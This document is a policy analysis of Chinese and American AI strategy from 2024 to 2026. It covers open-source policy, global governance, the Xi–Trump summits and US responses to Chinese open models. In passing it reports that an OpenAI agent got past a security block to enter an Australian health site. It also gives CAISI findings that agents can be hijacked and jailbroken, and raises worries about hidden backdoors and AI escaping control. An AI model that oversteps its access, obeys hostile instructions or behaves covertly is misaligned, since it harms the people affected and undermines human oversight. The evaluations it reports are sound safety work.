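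The State Council gives open source its own item in the AI Plus opinions. It wants communities that share models, tools and datasets, and it encourages universities to give students course credit for open-source contributions. The five-year plan has shorter promises to strengthen the open-source ecosystem. The most detailed text is the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, which the industry ministry (MIIT) and seven other agencies published in January 2026. The agencies want China to have a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem by 2027.

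None of these texts defines open source in AI or requires companies to publish the weights of their best models. Chorzempa notes that the five-year plan leaves labs such as Alibaba's free to become more closed. The planners mostly promise support to people who share their work, for reasons that their plans for industry help explain.

The first reason is faster adoption at home. By 2027, the eight agencies want three to five general-purpose models in deep use in manufacturing, 1,000 advanced industrial agents and 500 typical uses for others to copy. Their unusually detailed appendices include plans for AI that controls cement kilns, monitors yarn tension and schedules ship welding. A cement company is unlikely to train a large model from scratch, but it could download an open one, train it further on its own kiln records and run it inside the plant, so no supplier sees the data. Chinese companies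 also sell "all-in-one machines", servers with a Chinese model already installed.

MIIT and its partners want cloud companies to help bring open-source projects into factories, and they encourage local governments to give businesses "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers." Price matters in China, where Luong says customers are less willing to pay for software. In January 2026, the open model Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot, cost about a quarter as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and had the same score on a widely used index of model quality.

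Consumer adoption depends less on openness. China's most popular AI app is Doubao, with 382 million monthly users according to TechNode, and its owner, ByteDance, has mostly kept its leading models closed. People can use an app for homework help without access to the model's weights. Open models matter more to a factory with secret data, a hospital with its own computers, or a small software company that wants to build a product cheaply.

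Second, sharing models saves computing power. Suppose that ten companies each need a good model, that training one from scratch takes 100 units of computing power, and that adapting an existing one takes 5. If each company trains its own, they use 1,000 units in total. If one publishes its model and the other nine adapt it, they use 145, which leaves 855 units for running models for customers. Where chips are plentiful, this mainly saves money, but under export controls it also frees chips that Chinese companies might be unable to buy at any price.

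Charles Sun of Yale makes a similar argument about DeepSeek in the DigiChina forum. He writes that when computing power is scarce, it is rational for a company to give its model away and compete on efficiency. He writes that this strategy happens to serve the state's goals, but he doesn't think officials ordered it.

China gets only part of this saving in practice. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu all train their own large models, and the eight agencies warn against "rat race" competition in industry. The laboratories save some effort by learning from one another's published methods. DeepSeek, for example, helped popularize large open models that use only a small part of the network for each word, which makes them cheaper to run. Other Chinese laboratories now build models the same way.

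The third reason is to have foreign developers build on Chinese models. In the AI Plus opinions, the State Council asks for open-source projects with international influence. By March 2026, Luong reports, developers had published more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. That September, a state survey cited a global ranking of models by use in which Chinese teams had made all of the top six (央视新闻's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布* (2026)).

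Foreign users can help adoption inside China. If a programmer in Brazil gets Qwen to run on a cheaper chip and publishes the method, a factory in Hunan and its competitors in Vietnam can use it the next day, so countries share the gain. The eight agencies also want things that are harder to share: two or three Chinese companies that dominate ecosystems with global influence, and new open-source licenses that would form a "rules-based order" for AI. These aims are part of the same prize that Washington pursues by exporting its AI stack.

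Luong thinks adoption itself could give China a lead over the United States. Cheap open models get AI into more Chinese factories, the factories produce data on how machines and materials behave, and the data make the next models better at industrial work. The data may stay private even if the models are free to everyone. If this cycle happens on a large scale, the country that uses AI most will also have the best industrial AI, and chip controls will do little to stop it.

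The argument is plausible, but Luong offers more evidence for the first step than for the last. Records from a steel mill mainly improve models for steel mills, and the owner has good reason to keep them from competitors. The eight agencies' plan to create 100 high-quality industrial datasets suggests that companies weren't pooling enough data on their own. A factory also has to digitize its records before anyone can train a model on them, and many small manufacturers haven't done so.

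### Whether talk of adoption hides a race to the frontier

A skeptic could still doubt that adoption is Beijing's main goal. Chinese officials know that Washington restricts chip exports partly to slow China's most advanced AI, so they have a reason to emphasize industrial uses such as running cement kilns, whatever their real plans are. The chips and data centers they ask for would support either adoption or the development of advanced AI.

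Some of the evidence supports the skeptic. China's AI computing power grew by 177 percent in the year to June 2026, according to CCTV News (央视新闻). On paper, it now equals roughly 2.2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. China has also opened its first cluster of 100,000 AI chips built entirely with domestic technology. Industrial tasks such as inspecting welds don't require a cluster that large. It can serve a very large number of users, but linking so many chips closely is most useful for training large models.

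The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk openly of reaching general AI, as Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* acknowledges, and Beijing has not told them to stop. As in the US, the lack of a large state program doesn't show that the government is uninterested.

American companies, however, spend far more on AI than Chinese ones. Luong cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google made at least $350 billion of capital investments in AI in 2025, while China's main cloud companies made less than $40 billion. (Another estimate for China was $98 billion.) Comparing the largest models of that year, Luong says xAI's Grok 4 took about 33 times as much computing power to train as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. In the first half of 2026, investors put about 250 billion yuan ($35 billion) into Chinese AI, nearly twice as much as in all of 2025. But early in 2026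 the same four American companies planned to spend $650 billion that year.

State support has gone largely to making China self-sufficient and getting AI into use. Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report that Beijing was planning up to 500 billion yuan in new subsidies for chip companies. Some provinces have offered to cut data centers' electricity bills by as much as half, and the finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing. Cheap electricity and better chips would help a laboratory trying to build general AI, but vouchers that spread computing power over thousands of small businesses would not. A government rushing to build general AI would probably have concentrated that computing power in one or two laboratories.

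Beijing's decision to limit purchases of Nvidia's H200 is the best evidence against the idea that China is secretly racing to build general AI. A government that expected general AI soon, and thought the first country to build it would dominate the world, would have wanted every H200 it could get. Arcesati describes a compromise in which China allows some foreign chips for its most advanced work while Huawei and others catch up. China may still want to reach the frontier eventually, but it is accepting slower progress now to become independent of foreign chips.

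Official statements since the five-year plan have kept the same priorities. In the summer of 2026, a Politburo meeting again called for AI Plus and an "intelligent economy", according to the state newspaper Economic Daily. In October, new central guidelines on "productive forces" ordered full implementation of AI Plus. Economic Information Daily summarizes the guidelines as a program for AI phones, self-driving electric cars, humanoid robots and breakthroughs in basic theory. The great deal of money and work officials have put into these priorities suggests that the statements are sincere. This investment includes a robot factory in Guangxi that can make 10,000 humanoids a year.

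Whether China's leaders prefer adoption or have settled for it is unclear, and Luong leaves the question open. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress in April 2026 that China's focus on efficiency, adoption and robots had several causes, including constraints on its industry (Chan). If the constraints are the main cause, the policy could change once Huawei can supply enough good chips. What Chinese laboratories train on the new domestic clusters would be an early sign.

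It is also unclear whether China would keep its models open if it took a clear lead. As long as Chinese models are somewhat behind the best American ones, publishing them gives away little that the United States doesn't already have, and it brings users, free improvements and savings in computing power. If a Chinese laboratory were clearly ahead, publishing its weights would give everyone else the same advantage. Neither the AI Plus opinions nor the five-year plan commits Beijing to openness in that case.

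## China's global governance plan and the 2026 summits

Beijing wrote AI Plus and the 15th Five-Year Plan mainly for Chinese officials. When it addresses other countries, it describes AI as something everyone can share. It also discussed AI with its main competitor, the United States, at all three meetings between Xi and Trump in 2026.

### The Global AI Governance Action Plan

Premier Li Qiang announced China's plan for global AI governance on July 26, 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which combines a trade fair with a diplomatic meeting. The White House had released its own AI plan three days earlier. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) opens by calling AI "an international public good that benefits humanity".

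Published model weights, unlike chips, electricity and engineers, are close to a public good in the economic sense, because their maker can't keep others from using them and they don't run out. If all of AI were a public good, losing the race would harm a country very little, because it would get almost everything the winner got.

The plan's 13 points cover subjects from energy use to safety testing, and several call for wider adoption of AI in fields such as farming, health care and poverty relief. Under "capacity building", the plan encourages the leading AI countries to help developing ones build infrastructure, train people, set up joint laboratories and assemble datasets. Many sentences begin with "We need to", but none gives a sum of money or a deadline. The plan also doesn't assign the work to any Chinese agency, whereas the AI Plus opinions named one to coordinate.

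The plan's point on open source calls for cross-border developer communities, secure platforms and the sharing of basic resources, such as technical documentation and instructions for connecting software to a service. A company can publish these while keeping its model closed. The plan also limits the free flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources but does not specify who decides what is sensitive. Beijing could stop a Chinese company from publishing a very powerful model without contradicting the plan.

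The plan doesn't mention a world AI cooperation body. CNBC's *China releases AI action plan days after the U.S* (2025) reports that Li proposed one separately on the same day. The World AI Cooperation Organization was founded in Shanghai in 2026. An article in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* presents it as China's answer to the wishes of the Global South (developing countries) and accuses unnamed countries of bypassing the United Nations to form small clubs. The organization is open to poorer countries, but it is also a new forum based in China.

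### What China offered in Shanghai in 2026

At the next World AI Conference, on July 17, 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). On the same day, together with several other departments, the NDRC, the planning agency that coordinates AI Plus at home, published an action plan on international AI cooperation. The plan covers eight areas, including providing more high-quality data, improving access to computing power and promoting open-source development (Shanghai government, *China to step up global cooperation on AI*, 2026).

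These are weak commitments. Asia Times counts the partners but doesn't say what any of them will receive, and China could "improve access" to computing power by building one small data center. Wan Zhe, a researcher at Beijing Normal University, gives a fuller list in a November 2026 People's Daily article. Wan wants China to help build shared computing networks, offer small models for farming and disaster warnings, and set up training centers with groups such as the African Union and the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN. Wan also mentions an open-source zone for the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies. These are a scholar's proposals for how China might carry out the policy, not government commitments.

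Models will probably be the easiest part for China to provide. It can give the same weights to 28 partners at almost no cost, but each advanced chip installed in Nairobi is one fewer for Chinese companies, which are short of chips. Training courses and network equipment are also relatively cheap. Two scholars writing in Guangming Daily, a newspaper for intellectuals, therefore recommend mobile base stations, data platforms and teacher exchanges.

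### Shared benefit and dependence

Cheap Chinese models can benefit poor countries. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) puts the price of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at about $1.71 per million tokens, compared with $11.25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A health ministry with a fixed budget could get more than six times as much text from the Chinese model. It could also run the model on its own computers and keep patients' records in the country.

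The ministry may still become dependent on China. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country gets benefits worth 10 a year from Chinese AI and would get the same from an American system. If only the model is Chinese, switching might cost 1. If the data center, the engineers' training and the national technical standards are Chinese too, the benefits are still 10 a year, but switching might cost 15. China could then threaten to stop supplying parts and repairs, and demand concessions worth almost 15 before the country would rather switch.

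Most of this power comes from what surrounds the model rather than from the downloaded copy. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said in June 2026 that the winners in AI would be the companies that install systems, retrain workers and collect "annual fees", not the makers of models. He was talking about factories in China, but a Chinese company abroad could earn money the same way from a free model.

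China's action plan never mentions a race or a rival, and some evidence suggests that Beijing really wants to share AI. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity building by consensus, so even Washington did not block it. Wan wants partner countries to control their own data and train local people to maintain and modify the systems, skills that a supplier interested only in keeping customers dependent would avoid teaching.

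But China also wants influence over rules and standards. The 2025 plan calls for a "unified computing power standard system", and Wan hopes to end a few countries' dominance of rule-making. The state newspaper Global Times, quoted by Asia Times, expects China to earn "the standing it deserves in shaping AI's norms, rules and standards". In *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), ANSI also sees an ambition to shape global governance. ANSI coordinates American technical standards, so its members have an interest in the outcome. Osaji thinks China is seeking dominance through adoption instead of raw capability. He traces this partly to an "open-weight" principle in the 2017 plan, but the plan's principle was "open-source and open", and today's open language models did not exist in 2017.

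China also has a diplomatic reason to count itself among the countries that AI has left behind. *Qiushi* cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87 percent of large models and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital. If China is counted as a developing country, as it calls itself, it would share the other 13 percent of models with well over a hundred others. Yet *China Daily* had reported in 2025 that 40 percent of the world's large models were Chinese. Each figure suits its audience, and the two must be based on different ways of counting.

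Beijing seems to be claiming a different prize from Washington's, one it hopes to gain by spreading its technology abroad. Part of this prize is easy to share, because every country can have a say in the rules. It is harder to share the position of setting the standards that others adopt, which Washington also hopes to gain by exporting its AI stack. China gives more away than the United States does, and it doesn't tell its partners that they are helping it win.

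### Three meetings and two records

Xi has been more open about competition when speaking to Trump. In September he said the two countries "may have competition, but they may cooperate even more", and should "not guard against each other", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He was asking for limits on the competition, and perhaps for an end to chip controls.

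Earlier talks had achieved little. US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI before the new dialogue, and says the Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China treated the talks as a way to stabilize the whole relationship, as it had treated climate talks, while the Americans concentrated on national security and managing risk.

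The two governments' accounts of the 2026 meetings also differ:

| Meeting | AI in American accounts | AI in Chinese accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 14–15 | Trump said later that they had discussed it | Agreement to hold government talks on AI |
| Washington, September 24 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", a channel for "SI incidents" and an agreed term, "super intelligence" | An "AI dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents |
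| Shenzhen, November 19 | "Joint guardrails", and humans involved in military decisions | Preventing AI's security risks and keeping AI under human control |

AI was a minor subject in the written results of the May summit. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) does not include it among the main points of its comparison. It does note that the White House adopted Xi's phrase "constructive strategic stability" for the relationship. In July, while confirming that AI would be on the agenda again, Trump described the prize to reporters in circular terms: "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win."

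In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side in AI talks with China. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Laurie Chen, Reuters, 2026) describes them as the first official talks devoted only to AI in Trump's second term. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. At a summit a few days later, Trump and Xi approved a channel for such incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which is due to meet again by November. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and that the summit brought no major breakthroughs.

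The White House also announced, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence". China's official list of eight outcomes includes no such agreement and uses *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, throughout. The Chinese readout of the talks uses the same term even when paraphrasing Trump, who had told the United Nations two days earlier that the name "artificial intelligence" sounded fake.

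Beijing made a small concession in November by printing Trump's term "super intelligence" in its official English readout. In that text, which the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone published as *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Trump hopes for more cooperation in "farm products, energy, super intelligence and other fields", while Xi still says "AI". The Chinese version also uses *chaoji zhineng* (super intelligence) only for Trump's remarks. China's state broadcaster likewise treats the new term as an American renaming and calls the talks an AI dialogue in 央视新闻's *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). Xi may have agreed to the term in conversation, but these Chinese texts use it only when they report what Trump says or does, so "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is Washington's name for the talks and not a shared one.

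The records of the Shenzhen meeting also differ on military AI, which matters more. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the two presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how the reported agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The Chinese readout includes Xi's general call for human control but doesn't mention military decisions. It also doesn't mention a session of the new dialogue, although one was due that month.

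### What the incident channel can do

Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other.

One case in the state broadcaster's program came from a September CNN report that an AI tool had misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. American forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer checked the cargo report and found that AI had helped produce it. If the ship had been Chinese, a quick message might have prevented a confrontation.

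The other case shows a limit of the channel, since a government can't warn another about an incident its own companies haven't noticed or reported. In June, an OpenAI agent collecting medical data got past a security block and entered an Australian government health site. OpenAI discovered this only in August and informed Australia in September.

A government could support the incident channel under almost any view of the prize. An accidental clash would hurt both countries, so each gains from preventing one even if it still wants to win everything else. Common rules are more divisive because they could limit what the winner may do. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accepted the dialogue but warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. He also rejected "a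 globalist scheme of control". In Shenzhen, Trump repeated the objection to global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Kratsios's position makes sense for a government that expects to lead. The country with the most capable AI gives up the most when all countries accept the same limits, and it has only one vote in the UN General Assembly, the same as each of China's 28 partners. China gains from that arrangement as long as it is behind in chips and has support among developing countries. When a reporter asked on September 28 whether the new bilateral talks meant that China was changing its approach, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should remain the main channel, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik.

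Diao Daming, a professor at Renmin University, described the talks more ambitiously, telling Chinese state radio that they would give global AI governance "dual-engine" leadership. Countries that had heard China promise to end the dominance of a few might wonder whether it only wanted to share that dominance with the United States.

### The *Qiushi* essay on human survival

On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi* published an essay on the difficulties of governing AI worldwide. The essay, signed Qing Yuan, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also warns that AI could develop unintended goals, and even threaten human survival, during an "intelligence explosion" in which it rapidly becomes far more capable.

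*Qiushi* is the Party's main journal of theory, so its editors would not have published such a warning carelessly. Matt Sheehan considers it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The journal's website repeated the passage on November 27, which suggests that nobody senior had objected. The essay also says that AI must always remain "under human control", and the Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting attributes the same words to Xi.

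The essay is still not a policy. It doesn't carry a Party leader's byline, and jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take it as the journal's own view. The readout of Xi's remarks in Shenzhen contains nothing about human survival. Some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

The warning is one sentence in a long essay that also objects to export controls and argues for room for industrial innovation. Qing Yuan doesn't call for slower development. The essay proposes that countries build trust by first cooperating on less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. That may be realistic diplomacy, but it is a mild response to a possible threat to human survival.

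If the warning is right, it changes the value of being first. Let $W$ and $L$ be what the winner and loser of the race get if all goes well, $p$ the chance that the winner loses control of its AI, and $D$ the damage to each country if that happens. The winner can then expect $(1-p)W - pD$ and the loser $(1-p)L - pD$. The gap between them is

$$(1-p)(W-L).$$

The damage from losing control doesn't change how much each country prefers winning to losing, because it affects both equally. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 if control is kept, that losing the race is worth 0, and that there is a 20 percent chance of losing control, which would do 500 in damage to each country. The winner's expected payoff is $-20$ and the loser's is $-100$. Both would have been better off if nobody had built the system, yet each would still much rather win than lose. Fear of catastrophe is therefore not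 enough to end a race, because it gives both governments a reason to stop together but very little reason to stop alone.

This changes if one country thinks the other would be more careful. If the rival had only a 4 percent chance of losing control, the country that came second would also expect $-20$, and coming first would have no advantage. Talks about safety could therefore weaken the incentive to race even without a treaty, if each side learned enough about the other's precautions to trust them. The Shenzhen statements about human control don't provide that kind of information.

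Open models make trust harder because everyone who runs a copy has to be careful, not only the original developer. Qing Yuan recognizes some of the danger, blaming criminals for using open-source tools to mass-produce fake content and saying that flaws in widely used open models harmed companies in dozens of countries in 2026. The essay recommends open sharing of safety tools and more consistent rules for reporting flaws, but no limits on publishing models. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that publish the weights of their leading models, wants its next one to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports.

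## How both governments responded to strong open models, 2024 to 2026

The strategy documents rarely explain what happens to the prize when anyone can download a model nearly as good as the best one. The two governments' responses to such models are some evidence of what they believe. A government should have put less effort into leading if it thought open models had shrunk the prize, and otherwise should have kept competing for the lead or started competing over the open models themselves. This evidence is limited because governments also act out of habit, fear of hackers and the wish to avoid a trade dispute.

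### The American decision to watch and wait

In October 2023 President Biden asked the Commerce Department what to do about powerful models with published weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce agency that advises the president on telecommunications and the internet, received 332 public comments and answered in July 2024. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled them out for the future. An NTIA fact sheet (2024) advised the government to watch for risks but not restrict the weights of existing models.

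NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the additional harm people could do with them compared with closed models or older tools. If a criminal can get the same help from a closed chatbot, publishing the weights adds little danger. The agency also identified most of the benefits that the AI Action Plan would later list, and added that open models reduce a few large developers' control over the market.

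NTIA admitted that monitoring may prove a model is dangerous only after someone has built or released it, and nobody can recall published weights. The agency also recommended that officials measure how long open models take to match the abilities of leading closed ones, which partly addresses this problem. If the usual delay is eight months and a closed model becomes able to break into computers today, officials have about eight months to prepare for an open model that can do the same.

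NTIA thought American open models could win users abroad, since a country that can download a good model has less reason to build its own, and that those users would help the United States set international norms. But "countries of concern" such as China could use the weights to get around the chip controls, because they would need less computing power to have similarly good models. NTIA didn't know how large this effect was. Officials understood in 2024 that open models might reduce America's lead while adding to its influence, and they accepted that tradeoff. The choice was easier then, when the agency's examples of open developers were Meta, Google, Microsoft and four smaller organizations, none of them Chinese.

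### Why a standards body counted downloads

DeepSeek released R1 six months later, and the best-known open model was now Chinese. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. It compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks.

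The gap in ability was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The gap in security was much larger. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their work. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, the same model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

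CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did, and that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025. Neither figure measures how well a model works, but CAISI collected them because its assignment under the AI Action Plan was to assess the use of foreign AI, the state of international competition and foreign influence, as well as capabilities.

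The administration's attention to download numbers is good evidence that it counts other people's use of a model as part of the prize. If it cared only about having the most capable systems, downloads of a weaker model would hardly matter. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

Later figures were less alarming. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and judged it the most capable Chinese model so far. But a month after its release, it had only a tenth as many downloads as R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. So gpt-oss had at least roughly twice as many downloads as R1 in its first month, which suggests an American company could still win users by releasing an open model. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese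 Communist Party's talking points when tested in Chinese, but only 7 percent in English. A Chinese-speaking student in Malaysia might therefore notice censorship that an American programmer would rarely see.

CAISI's results on cost suggest that it did not tailor its findings to suit the commerce secretary. In 2025 it found that an American model could do similar work for 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the finding that the Chinese model was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

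### How far behind the open models are

CAISI measures the distance between models with a method from school testing. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$. The chance that the model completes the task is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}.$$

The office finds the values that best fit many models' results, then converts abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by about ten. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by $10^{460/400}$, or about 14, so on a task where the DeepSeek model has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

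CAISI also measures the gap in months, by finding an earlier American model of similar ability. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own tests had suggested a gap of two months. CAISI's estimate is probably better, because it chose its benchmarks in advance and included unpublished ones, which developers can't practice for.

Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, came closer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open model at its release in June. According to the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

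| Chinese open model | Month in 2026 | Closed American model of similar ability | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | GPT-5, overall | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June | GPT-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June | Opus 4.6, cybersecurity | 4 months |
| Zhipu's newest model | September | Mythos Preview, building cyberattack tools | 5 months |

Five months is only slightly less than the six that the committees think one can no longer count on in cybersecurity. More importantly, Mythos Preview had seemed too dangerous for general release in the spring, and by autumn people could download a model of comparable ability for free. The committees add that the Zhipu model's safeguards can be removed with a few thousand dollars of computing power.

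Other tests gave smaller gaps. In July, after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk "from months to weeks". Moonshot's Kimi K3 had taken first place in a ranking for frontend code, the visible part of websites and apps. It did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) describes a test in which the model had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The size of the lead therefore depends a lot on the task, and a government concerned mainly with hacking would see a larger lead than the frontend ranking suggests.

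Figures on use are rougher. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, says the three models that processed the most text on OpenRouter in October were all Chinese. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can switch between many models, so it probably attracts people who compare prices. Its figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and people who run models on their own machines. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, writes that Chinese open models account for most global AI workloads, but his source is an AI news site. The House committees more cautiously find that American companies use Chinese open models widely and that much of this use is hard to track.

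### The argument over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an online service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights within 11 days. The next day David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, called the model's top ranking "concerning" and warned that America could lose the race, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Later that month he wrote that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop" because Trump's light regulation was working (AFP's *US v China*). He used both statements to argue against regulating AI, so they are weak evidence of how worried he was.

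Some officials had wanted to restrict Chinese models for a while. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 they considered four measures:

- putting several Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organizations that American companies need a license to supply;
- a public warning about Chinese laboratories from the National Security Agency and the White House's cybersecurity office;
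- an executive order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach;
- a Commerce rule against Chinese open models, based on the department's power to protect supply chains.

Colleagues who opposed regulation blocked all four. After K3 appeared, when some of those colleagues had left, officials again discussed the Entity List, along with government purchasing rules and public pressure on companies that used Chinese models.

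Zhipu's case casts doubt on Axios's expectation that putting a laboratory on the Entity List would in effect cut off American access to its models. Zhipu is on the list, yet CAISI, itself part of the Commerce Department, downloaded Zhipu's GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on CAISI's own cloud servers. The list mainly controls what Americans send to a company, and downloading a model sends it almost nothing. A listing could still deter companies from buying a Chinese laboratory's online service.

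In November, the House committees made the fullest case for action. They compared Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace that equipment. The committees think models could be worse, because developers can download, adapt and rename them, then build them into products whose buyers may never learn where the models came from.

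The comparison is weaker for open models than for network equipment. Airbnb, one of the companies the committees investigated, says it uses only a few Chinese models and runs them through American providers. Alibaba can't read the data or turn those copies off. A developer could still have trained a model to behave badly in rare circumstances that ordinary tests miss. The committees also warn that a cheap model can become expensive once a company depends on it, but the company can keep using its old copy while it looks for a replacement.

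The strongest evidence for restricting American companies' use of Chinese open models concerns crime. In late September and early October, hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly using a Chinese open-source tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Restricting American companies wouldn't prevent such attacks, though, because criminals could still download the model. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* says K3's combination of strong coding, open weights, low cost and missing guardrails delighted technologists and alarmed security officials. Most of the qualities that make K3 useful to startups are also useful to hackers.

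Opponents replied that restrictions would mainly protect American companies from cheaper rivals. Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories, which he called a duopoly, of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. An Axios source said these laboratories or their allies brought the administration a new idea for a ban every three to five months. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said he had not taken part in any conversation with officials about banning Chinese open models. Jensen Huang said American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use them, though Nvidia sells chips to run models from any country. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably profit from a ban, so their warnings deserve careful examination, but their financial interest doesn't reduce the risk of hacking.

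Some people on both sides wanted better American open models. The House committees found that no American open model could compete on both price and performance, and they put "Build the American Alternative" first among their recommendations. By then money was already going into such models, though most of it seems to be private. Reflection AI, an American startup, published its first open model, Beam, in October. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Nvidia has invested about $800 million in the company.

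Nvidia's investment partly addresses a problem the AI Action Plan left unsolved. A company that sells access to models loses revenue by giving one away, while a chip company that does so gains customers for its chips. But Nvidia also benefits when people run Kimi or Qwen on its chips, so it has less reason than the government to care whether the winning open model is American.

### What Washington had decided by December

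The clearest decision was not to regulate open models before release. In August the White House settled on a framework under which companies can voluntarily submit closed models for government review. It states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition, an inference that fits what Sacks had been saying.

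The US government was stricter about its own systems. Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026) reports that the Pentagon barred Alibaba and Baidu from defense contracts from June 30. This matters little for a model that nobody has to buy. By late October Washington had also banned DeepSeek in government agencies. Experts in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) thought the ban might lead software and cloud companies to avoid Chinese models. Officials had not always been careful; in September Reuters found that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

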